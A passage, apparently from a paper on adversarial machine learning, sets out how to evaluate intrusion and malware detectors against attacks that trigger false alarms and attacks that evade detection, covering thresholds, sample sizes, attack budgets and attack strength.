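Reducing false alarms may lead to few additional missed attacks in ordinary use. In their tests on recorded network traffic, removing the part of the system that argues against hasty responses raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 21.2%, while the share of attacks caught rose only from 96.1% to 96.3%. But they report neither the size of any perturbation nor a total variation distance, so the tests don't show how well the system or the bound holds up under attack.

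### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report results for false alarms and evasion separately, with the error rates before and during each attack. If it tests a defence, the experimenter should reset the threshold so that the false-positive rate on unaltered data is the same with and without the defence. Otherwise, an apparent gain against one attack may come only from moving the threshold.

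The attacked inputs should be random samples from both classes, chosen by the same rule. Herzog and colleagues count an evasion only if the detector caught the malware before the attack, and a false alarm should likewise count only if the detector passed the benign input before the attack. The samples should also be large. By Hoeffding's inequality, a success rate measured on 1,000 independent inputs is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% confidence. That is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 80%, but not 0.1% from 1%, and the latter difference matters greatly for false alarms.

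The experimenter should give both attackers the same budget, measured in the same way, and repeat the tests with several budgets. If real attackers can change different features in benign and malicious inputs, a second test should limit each attack to the features that real attackers can change. The experimenter should also check that altered benign inputs are still harmless and that altered malicious ones still do harm.

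Finally, the attacks must be strong enough that their failure is evidence of a robust detector. Herzog and colleagues evaded one neural-network detector 30% of the time with an attack that could only query it, and 100% of the time with one that knew its internal workings. A false-alarm test that used only the weaker kind of attack could make a detector look much safer than it is. Running several attack algorithms in both directions, and adding random noise as a simple check, would reduce this risk. Where possible, the experimenter should also report a certified lower bound on the change each attack needs.
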